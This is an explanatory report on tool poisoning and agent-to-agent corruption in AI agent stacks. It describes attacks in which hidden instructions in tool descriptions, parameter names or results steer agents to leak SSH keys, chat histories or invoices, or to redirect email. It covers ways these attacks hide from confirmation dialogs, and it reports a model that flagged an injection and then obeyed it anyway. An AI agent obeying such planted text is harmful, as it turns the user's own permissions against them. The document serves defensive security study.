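# Tool poisoning and the spread of corruption between AI agents, and how monitoring systems detect them

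## What is an agent stack, and why can text from outside steer it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task. It acts through tools, which are ordinary programs, often supplied by third parties. The model relies on the supplier's description to determine what a tool does, and on the text the tool returns to determine what happened. *Tool poisoning* means hiding instructions to the model in the description or the returned text. Many organisations now run several agents that pass work to one another, so an agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction can mislead the others, which is called *agent-to-agent corruption*. To catch either problem, operators use *monitors*, which are components outside an agent's own reasoning that observe its activity and may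 raise an alert or block an action.

An *agent stack* consists of the models, the programs that run them, the tools, the memory and the connections between agents. Tool poisoning exploits the ordinary way these parts pass text to each other, so it doesn't require a bug in any of them.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user tells an assistant to check whether it will rain in New York this afternoon and, if so, to move an outdoor meeting indoors. A program called the *harness* builds a prompt from the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt is a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The harness also includes a list of the available tools and sends everything to the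 model, which produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call.

In the example, the model requests a forecast. The harness makes the call, appends the forecast to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model reads that rain is coming and requests a calendar change. The harness makes that call too and appends the confirmation. The model then writes a short message to the user, and the loop stops.

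At each step, the model chooses what to do based on the text in the prompt. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model can read and write in one call. In Codex, each prompt contains the whole previous prompt with new material added at the end, so a sentence from an early tool result is still there when the model makes its thirtieth decision. Once the text passes a threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute, which may or may not include a planted instruction.

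The harness also controls permissions. Codex runs its own shell commands in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which must enforce their own limits.

### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers now send the command and the user's input separately, so the database cannot run the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models cannot be fixed this way. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. If a recruiter uses a model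 to score a CV that contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate, the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the hidden ones in the same form.

This argument alone doesn't quite settle the matter, because a system that predicts tokens could still learn to treat text differently according to its label. Developers use special markers to show the model which parts of the prompt came from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to rank these sources. Whether models reliably follow that ranking has to be tested.

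Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role markers determine which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the trace that the marker left. They then took messages from 200 real conversations and placed the text written by users inside tool markers, which is roughly what happens when a web page contains a command. If the markers determined the role, the classifier should have labelled this text "tool". Across four open-weight models, it instead gave "user" an average probability of 76–88% and "tool" never more than 20%, so the style of the text outweighed its marker.

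Attacks tended to succeed more often when the planted command registered more strongly as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate was 2% in the group where the command registered least as user text and 70% in the group where it registered most.

The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may differ internally. Training also clearly has some effect, since in another of the group's experiments all but one of the models obeyed a standard planted command in at most 2% of runs. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models recognising familiar attacks, because a type of injection the group devised raised the rate to 56–70%. That explanation fits their data, but confirming it would require similar measurements on the largest models. Designers face much the same problem either way, because the boundary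 between instructions and data is a learned tendency, stronger in some models than in others, and no part of the machinery enforces it.

### How a tool server's text reaches the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools. The *host* is the application the user works with, and in most agents it is the same program as the harness. The host creates a *client* for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one *server*, the program that offers the tools. A server can run on the user's own machine or belong to a company elsewhere. The full conversation history stays with the host, and by design a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers.

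This separation limits what servers can read but does much less to limit what they can influence, because the host gathers text from all of them into a single context. For example, the weather server cannot see the calendar server's traffic, but the model processes text from both together.

A client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with each tool's name, a description, and a schema that sets out its inputs. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, described as getting current weather for a location. Its one parameter, the location, has its own description, which asks for a city name or zip code. To check the weather in New York, the model calls the tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the location, and the server returns the temperature and conditions as text. The model never receives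 the tool's code. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for generating descriptions from a tool's code, points out that the model relies entirely on the description when it selects a tool.

A server's text enters the model's context through tool descriptions, parameter descriptions and results. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, audited the code of twelve widely used frameworks and found that all three reach the model word for word, with no deliberate check. The model uses the tool description to plan, the parameter description to fill in the arguments, and the result to decide what to do next. A hostile weather server could put an instruction in the description of `get_weather`, in the description of its location parameter, or in the forecast it returns. The model sees the forecast only if it calls the tool, but both descriptions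 arrive with the tool list, before the user's task has begun. OpenAI's interface puts tool definitions near the start of the prompt, ahead of anything the user typed.

(MCP servers can also supply documents and ready-made prompts, which are further routes of the same kind.)

The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs. It only recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, and that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The binding duty to clean up results therefore rests with the server, which is the party an attacker would control.

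Revisions to MCP have not closed this gap so far. The protocol launched with no authorization framework, and every revision since has added to one (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). These rules govern who may connect and with which credentials, but they do not limit what a properly connected server writes in a tool description. The July 2026 revision, which the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes as the largest since launch, removed the lasting session between client and server and lets clients keep a copy of the tool list for as long as the server permits. The description is still a field of free text. The project plans its next release for 30 March 2027.

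### What orchestration adds

Much agent software now divides a job among several models. An *orchestration framework* connects models, tools and agents and passes text between them. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a lender, where a planning component splits a loan application into subtasks. One agent extracts the applicant's data from the documents, another computes a preliminary credit score, and others check compliance and screen for fraud. A shared store keeps the applicant's record, the progress of the work and the reference material the agents consult.

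An agent that takes on part of another agent's task is a *sub-agent*. Its answer enters the delegating agent's context as text, much like a tool result. Text can also spread through shared memory. An agent may read a note today that a different agent wrote last week after opening a document that nobody else in the system has seen. Adimulam and colleagues describe a design that checks outputs against a defined schema before they enter the shared state. Such a check catches a malformed record, but it would pass a well-formed record with an instruction in its comments field.

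Agents from different organisations need a common protocol, and the best-known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), reduces the protocol to four objects. An *agent card* is a public file that describes who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A *task* is the unit of work, a *message* carries text or data between the agents, and an *artifact* is what the task produced. Unlike MCP, which standardises how an agent uses a tool, A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another.

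A2A has close counterparts to MCP's entry points. An agent that routes work reads the skills listed on an agent's card to decide where to send a task, just as a model reads tool descriptions, and the artifact comes back as a tool result does. But A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller can't see its tools, memory, model or plan. In Ghumare's example, a planning agent asks an outside vendor's agent for a driving route. The planner sees only the route, even if the vendor's agent has just read a poisoned web page.

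### The confused deputy and its attacker

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and introduced *indirect prompt injection*, in which hostile instructions reach a model through material it reads. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and on its own test applications. Text hidden from human visitors to a web page was enough to affect the assistant in the browser's sidebar. An attacker could also email the text to a system that processes messages automatically. The paper compared processing such text to running arbitrary code, and it anticipated that injections would spread through email assistants that both read and send messages and through memory that several applications share. Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection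 carried by a tool's description, parameter fields or results.

The agent is then a *confused deputy*, an older computer security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The weather server has no access to the user's calendar or mail, but the agent does. If the agent follows an instruction in the forecast, it uses the user's permissions on the attacker's behalf, and each call it makes carries valid credentials.

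David C argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should focus on limiting what it can do. On this view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. One rule he recommends is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is simple, but it would stop the assistant in the weather example from moving the meeting based on a stranger's forecast, even though the user asked it to.

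In Shaikh and Montaruli's threat model for tool poisoning, the attacker controls one or more of the MCP servers in the victim's configuration, and so can write the tool descriptions, parameter fields and results. To gain this control, the attacker only has to publish a server that the victim installs. The attacker cannot change the system prompt, the user's messages, the framework's code or the model's weights. The attacker may want to steal files, trigger actions the user never intended, or leave something in memory that outlasts the session.

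The *TRUSTDESC* study by Ye and colleagues found that attackers in practice rarely put malicious code in their tools, even though a server the victim has installed could contain malware. The likely reason they use text instead, the study suggests, is that malware detection works well, while tool descriptions have had no comparable check.

Greshake and colleagues considered a weaker attacker, who controls some content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, but no server. The tool that fetches this content can work exactly as described.

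## How does a malicious tool take over an agent that uses it?

A malicious tool takes over an agent by supplying text that the model follows as an instruction. The agent then carries out the harmful action using its own permissions. Published attacks differ in where the text is placed, when it reaches the model and how much of it the user can see.

### A poisoned description

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents. Invariant Labs built a server with a single tool, a calculator that correctly added two numbers. The tool also had a spare text parameter, and the tool's description contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents in that parameter.

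The company connected the server to Cursor, an AI code editor. Before calling the calculator, the agent opened the file where Cursor keeps its MCP settings, which often includes credentials for other servers. It also opened the user's SSH keys, which let a person log in to remote machines. It then passed the contents to the calculator in the spare parameter, and the tool sent them to the attacker's server.

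Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a short name for the tool and simplified arguments. Even the expanded view left out the full input, so the SSH key never appeared on screen. The user saw what looked like a request to add two numbers, although the model had the tool's whole description in its context.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-identical test run on seven MCP clients in November 2025. Cursor again read both files. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue did not, and the researchers attribute this to the model these clients ran, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. The other three clients gave partial protection. How often the attack works therefore depends heavily on the model, but the text arrived by the same route in every client.

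### A tool the agent never calls

The calculator attack ended with a call to the malicious tool, but an attack can work without one because the tool's description is already in the model's context. The security firm Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping". Its *Jumping the line* demonstrates the attack with a description that caused models to start every shell command they produced with an extra command, which let others on the machine read and change the user's home directory. The attack worked on Claude Desktop and the other clients the firm tested while they were using other tools.

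Asking for the user's consent before a tool runs doesn't stop this attack, because the malicious tool never runs. MCP's separation between servers doesn't stop it either, since the model can carry out one server's instructions with another server's tools.

Invariant Labs used the same method to redirect email. It connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. When the user asked the agent to email a particular recipient, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead. The agent didn't mention the change, which appeared in the log only in the arguments of the email call. The company calls it *tool shadowing* when a malicious tool's description changes how the agent uses a different, trusted tool. This is possible because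 nothing in the prompt prevents one tool's description from affecting how the agent uses another.

Two later papers, *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) and *MCP-DPT* (2026), use "shadowing" differently, to mean giving a tool a name or description so close to a trusted tool's that the model may call the wrong one. Exact copies of a name are fairly easy to block. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli tested, refuses to register two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 of their 45 attack scenarios before any model was involved. This rule would not have stopped the email attack, where the tools had different names and the model called the right one.

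### A description that changes after approval

Even a user who reads every description before approving a server may not see what the model later reads, because MCP lets the server change a description after approval. Invariant Labs calls such a change a *rug pull*. The new text reaches the model when the client next loads the tool list. According to the company, some clients in April 2025 showed users the original description but did not notify them of changes.

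Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) describes an attack that used both a rug pull and shadowing. The user's agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server, which can read and send messages, and to a malicious server that offered a random fact of the day. The fact tool was harmless when the user approved it. When the malicious server launched a second time, it supplied a new tool description that changed how the agent used WhatsApp. In the test, which again used Cursor, the agent then used the trusted WhatsApp server to send the user's chat history to the attacker's phone number while sending an ordinary message. The attack didn't require the agent to call the fact tool.

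Cursor again asked for confirmation, and the dialog showed the message call's recipient and text. The recipient appeared only as a phone number, which is hard to check for anyone who relies on a contact list. The text looked like a short greeting because the chat history was further along the same line, outside the visible part of the window. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, an independent commentary on both disclosures, that Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, so nothing on screen suggested there was more to read.

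Willison thinks clients can prevent rug pulls if they show users a tool's first description and warn them when it changes. Such a warning would have caught the WhatsApp attack at the second launch, but not the calculator, because its description was malicious from the start.

The two Invariant Labs posts demonstrate that the attacks worked on a real product in the spring of 2025, but they don't report how many attempts failed.

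### Parameter fields and results

The model reads a tool's whole definition, which includes the description, each parameter's name and type, any default values, and which parameters are required. In *Poison everywhere*, a post for the security company CyberArk, Kosman (2025) put instructions in four of the places other than the description and tested each one in Cursor.

| Where the instruction sat | What happened |
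|---|---|
| The parameter's type | Cursor rejected the definition as invalid, and the attack failed |
| The list of required parameters | The model tried to comply, but Cursor rejected the call because it contained an unknown parameter |
| An extra field that is not part of the standard definition | Cursor passed it on, and the model complied |
| The parameter's name, with a clean description | The model inferred from the name which private file to supply, and supplied it |

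The model receives a tool's parameter names and other text fields together with its description. Users may find the description on a client's settings page, but they can't judge the other fields from it. Parameter names are the hardest to classify as instructions or labels, because legitimate tools also rely on them to get the right content from the model. The model infers what to supply from a hostile name in the same way as from a helpful one.

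A poisoned result arrives after the model has called the tool. Kosman demonstrated this with a calculator whose description was clean. The first call returned a false error message: the calculator needed the contents of a private file before it could continue. The model treated this as a fault to fix, so it read the file through another server and called the calculator again with the contents. The calculator then returned the correct sum. A user who looked only at the final answer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

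In a second version, the tool fetched the weather for a given date. Its code only forwarded the date to an outside weather service and returned the service's reply, which contained the false error. Someone who inspected the tool's code and description before installing it would have found nothing wrong, because the hostile text did not exist yet.

The attacker may not need to control any server or service behind the tool. Two days after its WhatsApp post, Invariant Labs added an experiment in which the attacker only sent the victim a WhatsApp message. When the agent asked the trusted server for a list of recent chats, the result included the hostile message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. Greshake and colleagues had considered this weaker kind of attacker, who controls some content but no tool.

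The company found poisoning a tool's results harder than poisoning its description, and the attack worked only after the company adapted its original instructions. It suggested that training may have taught models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, or that results are less prominent in the context, but it tested neither explanation. If the first is right, training models to rank sources by authority made the attack somewhat harder.

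### An invoice agent, step by step

In June 2026 Microsoft described how the same techniques could be used against a company's finance department. The department has built an agent with three tools to help its analysts handle supplier invoices. One tool reads the company's database of approved suppliers, another handles email with suppliers, and the third, which an outside firm runs, checks suppliers' bank details against a reference database. The service's owner has reviewed and approved the outside tool, but nobody has done a separate security review.

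The attack begins when a developer at the outside firm publishes an update. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but its description now contains instructions to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the next bank check. The text presents this as a requirement for detecting fraud.

In the second phase, which Microsoft calls silent re-trust, the agent's platform picks up the new description automatically. Some configurations require new approval when a description changes, but this one does not, so the new instructions take effect without anyone reading them.

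The third phase begins some time later, when an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier and the agent acts for the first time. It retrieves the unpaid invoices, which the analyst never mentioned, and sends the summary to the outside tool in an extra parameter.

In the last phase, the outside server returns a plausible confirmation that the bank details are valid and forwards the invoice summary to the attacker. The analyst receives an answer to the original question with no sign of the attack. According to Microsoft, default configurations may not raise an alert.

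| Event | Why it looks legitimate | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The description changes | The update comes from an approved supplier, and updates are normal | The new text redirects the agent, and nobody reviews it |
| The agent reads unpaid invoices | The analyst has permission to read them, and the agent inherits it | The analyst's question did not require them |
| The agent calls the outside tool | The tool is on the approved list, and checking bank details is its job | The call carries data that the check does not need |
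| The tool returns an answer | The answer is plausible and fits the question | The server has passed the summary to the attacker |

A system that checks permissions one action at a time would allow each of these actions. Someone has to look at the analyst's question, the invoices and the contents of the outgoing call together to notice that the invoices don't belong. Microsoft attributes the weakness to the trust boundary between the systems and says that the pattern does not exploit a flaw in its Copilot product. Microsoft is describing its own software, but its account is consistent with the mechanism, since the agent followed the instructions in its context.

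Microsoft presents the scenario as a pattern. It reports that such techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but it doesn't name or describe any affected organisation. The scenario is best read as an account of how an attack would work, and it doesn't establish whether a particular company has suffered one.

### What an approval prompt can and cannot catch

Willison advised treating the MCP specification's recommendation of human approval as mandatory, but most open-source software does not. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what happens by default in 41 popular open-source applications and developer toolkits when a model calls an MCP tool. They found no approval step in 32 of them (all 16 toolkits and 16 of the 25 applications). Many toolkits offer one, but developers have to turn it on.

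A server can also ask the user for confirmation through the host, but this is rare. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in MCP's official registry, such as those that delete data or move money, have no built-in confirmation step. Some server authors say they expect the host to ask. Yao and colleagues assumed that servers were honest, and a malicious server has even less reason to ask.

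When a confirmation prompt does appear, it covers the action but not the text that caused it. Shaikh and Montaruli note that in Agno, a framework with an optional confirmation step, the user can reject the call, but the poisoned description stays in the model's context and can influence the next decision. The user also has to recognise that the call is wrong. Both Invariant Labs attacks got through a confirmation dialog that omitted or obscured the detail the user needed to recognise this. Huang and colleagues found that by November 2025 the dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline contained every parameter, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values in full.

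Better displays do help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using requests much like the invoice case. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, then ask permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the problem is how the file was made.

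Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
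| The same facts, arranged to link the request to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The further gain from rearranging the same facts is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the plausible range included no effect. Even with the best screen, people let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long over each decision as with the simplest screen. The volunteers judged only twelve requests in about twenty minutes, and someone who sees prompts all day is likely to look less closely. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people and also found widespread susceptibility to deception by a compromised agent.

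Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern routine commands, so the figure doesn't show that users approve dangerous ones. In an Anthropic test summarised by Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered fifty or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used these figures to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automatic check, but one would expect this kind of decline in repetitive work.

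Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless the server had labelled a tool as harmless. Across the 25 applications, the share of pairings of an application with a destructive tool that have no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But for tools that are not destructive, the share of pairings in which users face a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The calculation relies on labels that the server writes, and under the specification, clients are not to trust those labels unless they trust the server.

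A prompt can still stop an action before it happens. When Yao and colleagues ran live checks on two hosts that did ask for approval, cancelling the dialog prevented the deletion. Approval works best when the harm is visible in the call itself, as with an unfamiliar recipient or the deletion of a named file. In the invoice agent's case, a dialog showing the full bank check would at least have given the analyst a chance to notice the thirty invoices in it. But Trail of Bits cautions that people often use AI assistants for tasks at the edge of their expertise, where they are poorly placed to spot a harmful addition to a command.

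### What sandboxes and type checks still limit

Running only the malicious server in a sandbox protects the user's computer from the server's code, but it doesn't change the text the server sends to the agent. Invariant Labs made this point about the WhatsApp attack, which required no hostile code on the user's machine except a server that returned text.

A sandbox around the agent is more useful. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that, even after a successful injection, the sandbox prevents changes to critical configuration files and system files, and blocks reads of files that the user's settings deny. Without it, a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. In the calculator attack, a sandbox would have protected the SSH keys if it had blocked access to them and had also covered the tool the agent used to read files. Codex's sandbox,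 for example, would not cover a file-reading tool from an outside server.

The sandbox would have done little to protect the WhatsApp user or the finance department. In both cases the agent needed access to the data to do its job, and the data left through a channel that the user or the company had approved. A sandbox strict enough to block that channel would also have disabled the tool.

Sandboxing can reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval, because the harness can let it act freely within fixed limits and ask only when it needs to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer permission prompts in the company's internal use. However, someone has to maintain the limits, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding because each new capability needs its own configuration.

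Type checking is the narrowest of these controls. It verifies that a tool's definition has the right structure and that each argument is of the declared type, such as a number where the tool expects one. In Kosman's tests, it stopped the instruction in the type field because a sentence is not a valid type. It also blocked the call that contained an unknown parameter, but only after the model had tried to comply. A stricter client could also have rejected the nonstandard field, leaving the attacker fewer places to put instructions.

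A hostile tool description is still a valid string, so it passes type checking. Shaikh and Montaruli found this in Pydantic AI, which checks the structure of parameters carefully but has no rule about what a description may contain. A type checker cannot have such a rule, because the model needs free text to learn what a tool does, and only the meaning of that text shows whether it explains the tool or misdirects the model.

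## How often do current models and frameworks fall for poisoned tools?

Invariant Labs, Kosman and others demonstrated that a poisoned tool can take over an agent, but their demonstrations don't show how often such attacks succeed. In the largest measurement, published in November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli attacked 18 models through 12 frameworks and succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. The rate depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

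### What counted as a success

In each run, the researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers. The legitimate server offered five working tools, three for files and two for exchanging data over the web. The malicious server supplied the poisoned text. The researchers planted a secret in a folder the agent could read, then gave the agent a harmless task and let it execute the tools it called. A decoy server stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received.

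They ran 45 attack scenarios on every pairing of a model with a framework, which makes 9,720 runs. One of the twelve "frameworks" was OpenAI's bare programming interface, which served as a baseline. The *attack success rate* is the share of valid runs in which the attack achieved the effect that the test defines. Errors ended 237 runs, and the researchers skipped another 268, mostly because four frameworks didn't support GPT-5.5. That left 2,113 successes and 7,102 failures:

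2,113 / (2,113 + 7,102) = 22.9%

The evidence for these successes varies in strength.

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a tool call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request also reached the decoy server, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret itself reached the decoy server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

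Verified theft was therefore much rarer than the headline rate, at under 3% of valid runs. But in 1,067 of the runs in the first row, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which in the test only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real malicious server would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290 runs, the agent read a planted file and sent nothing. A real attacker would probably have gained something in well over 2.8% of valid runs, though the exact rate can't be determined from the study.

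The overall rate is reliable. Shaikh and Montaruli checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and when they repeated the whole experiment, the rate changed by 0.1 percentage points. About 6.5% of individual runs came out differently the second time, so the result for any single combination of model, framework and scenario is partly due to chance.

The study provides less evidence about which kinds of attack work best. Poisoned descriptions account for 26 of the 45 scenarios and succeeded 27.2% of the time. Most other categories seem to have only one scenario each, including the category with the highest success rate (51.9%), so a different example could easily change their ranking. Instructions hidden in invisible characters never worked in 209 valid runs.

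### Differences between models

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
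| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

All the models received the same system prompts and tool definitions, so the differences come from the models and the services that host them. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible cause is how much each developer invests in safety training, but they had no measure of that investment.

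A model that rarely manages a tool call will have a low rate in a test like this one, whether or not it would resist the attack. The researchers didn't test whether each model could complete the tasks with no attack present. Trouble with tool calls may partly explain the results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Their rates didn't vary at all across nine of the frameworks, whereas Llama 4 Maverick's varied by 36.5 percentage points.

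The attack succeeded in 2 of Claude Fable 5's 465 valid runs. In dozens of other runs, the provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced any output, and the study counts those as errors. Counting them as failed attacks would leave the success rate at 0.4%. Counting them all as successful attacks would raise it to 13.5%, but that makes little sense because a refused request leaks nothing, although it does leave the user's task undone. The treatment of errors matters little for the study as a whole. The overall rate would be 22.4% if every error counted as a failed attack and 24.9% if every error counted as a successful one.

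### Recognising an attack and obeying it anyway

Claude Sonnet 5 fell for the attack in ten runs. In four of them, it first wrote that the text was a prompt injection, then made the call specified in the text.

Four runs are too few to estimate how often a model requests a tool call after warning that it is an attack. This can happen because an ordinary harness acts on the tool calls a model requests and doesn't block a call when the accompanying text describes it as an attack. Training can make a model more likely to write the warning without making it equally less likely to request the call.

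The number of explicit refusals is a poor measure of resistance. Opus 4.8 produced 223 refusals that cited the poisoned description, yet the attack succeeded in only 8 of its 530 valid runs. Sonnet 4.5 refused explicitly in only 17 of the 453 runs in which it resisted. In most of the others, it presumably carried on with the user's task without mentioning the hostile text. This protects the user just as well in that run, but leaves them unaware that a connected server is malicious.

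### What the frameworks contribute

Nine of the twelve setups, including the baseline with no framework (25.3%), had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, a spread small enough to be due to chance. The other eight did about as well as the baseline, as one would expect, since none of them deliberately checks a tool's text.

The remaining three differ for reasons that have little to do with security.

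Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%. Its ban on duplicate tool names, described earlier, blocked 14 scenarios, and the study scored the 250 affected runs as failed attacks. Excluding those runs, Pydantic AI's rate would be 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, in the middle of the other nine.

AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and no request from it reached the decoy server. The model still generated the malicious call, but the AG2 component that executes calls rarely completed it. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for security based on this result, because connecting the tools differently would let the same call through.

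Smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. Most frameworks give the model a structured list of tools, but smolagents presents them as commented Python code and has the model write code that uses them. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training on structured tool definitions carries over poorly to this format. Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't test it separately.

The choice of framework can still matter for a given model, even though the frameworks have similar averages. The median gap between a model's best and worst results across the nine frameworks was 10.2 percentage points. These differences cancel out in the average, but a company that deploys one model in one framework gets the rate for that pair.

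### Why MCPTox reported higher rates

The best-known earlier figure is a 72.8% attack success rate from *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. For each of 1,348 test cases, the researchers added a poisoned tool's description to the prompt alongside the server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tool call it produced.

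The 72.8% in MCPTox is the rate for the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini, while the 22.9% in the newer study is an average over all models, so the two figures don't show that agents became three times safer in a year. The average in MCPTox was 36.5%, over 20 combinations of a model and a reasoning setting. The highest rate for a model in the newer study was 49.7%.

The two studies also count different events. Wang and colleagues counted the call the model intended to make, whether or not it would have worked. Under their rule, many of the AG2 runs that the newer study scored as failures would probably have counted as successes. But they counted an attack as successful only if the harmful call was to a genuine tool, because a call to the poisoned tool itself would be easier to notice. Calls to the poisoned tool made up 18.9% of the failed attacks in MCPTox, while half of the successes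 in the newer study were calls to the malicious server's own tools.

The models and attacks also changed. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and its rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the newer one. No single difference in counting rules seems likely to explain a gap that large, and R1 may have struggled to make tool calls in the newer test. Whatever the cause, a rate from one study can't serve as the baseline for the other.

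In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the descriptions of tools they had written themselves, to nudge three models towards using sensitive data. They used a third measure, counting any unsafe tool call, and found such calls in up to 36% of trials.

### Does better instruction-following make a model more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues argue that models better at following instructions should be easier to attack, because a poisoned description works only if the model follows it. Their clearest evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of models whose step-by-step reasoning can be turned on and off. With reasoning on, the attack success rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8% for the version with 8 billion parameters, and from 23.7% to 58.5% for the version with 32 billion. It also rose for the two other sizes they tested.

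The evidence on model size is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest version to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, so the rate fell at two of the three steps up in size.

Shaikh and Montaruli found opposite trends at two developers. Mistral's models fit the argument, since Mistral Large 3 had a rate of 43.7%, compared with 34.3% for the much smaller Ministral 3 and 21.6% for the older Mistral Large 2. Anthropic's two older-generation models, however, had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%, while the three newer ones stayed below 2% even though they are better at following instructions.

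Differences in both capability and training may explain these conflicting results. A weak model may fail to steal a file because it loses track of the steps. A more capable model can complete them, so the outcome depends on whether its developer has trained it to disregard instructions from tools. This explanation fits the results from both developers, but it rests on a handful of models, and nobody outside the companies knows how their training differed. The results do show that a buyer can't infer a model's resistance to planted instructions from its size, release date or general ability.

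### Attackers who adapt

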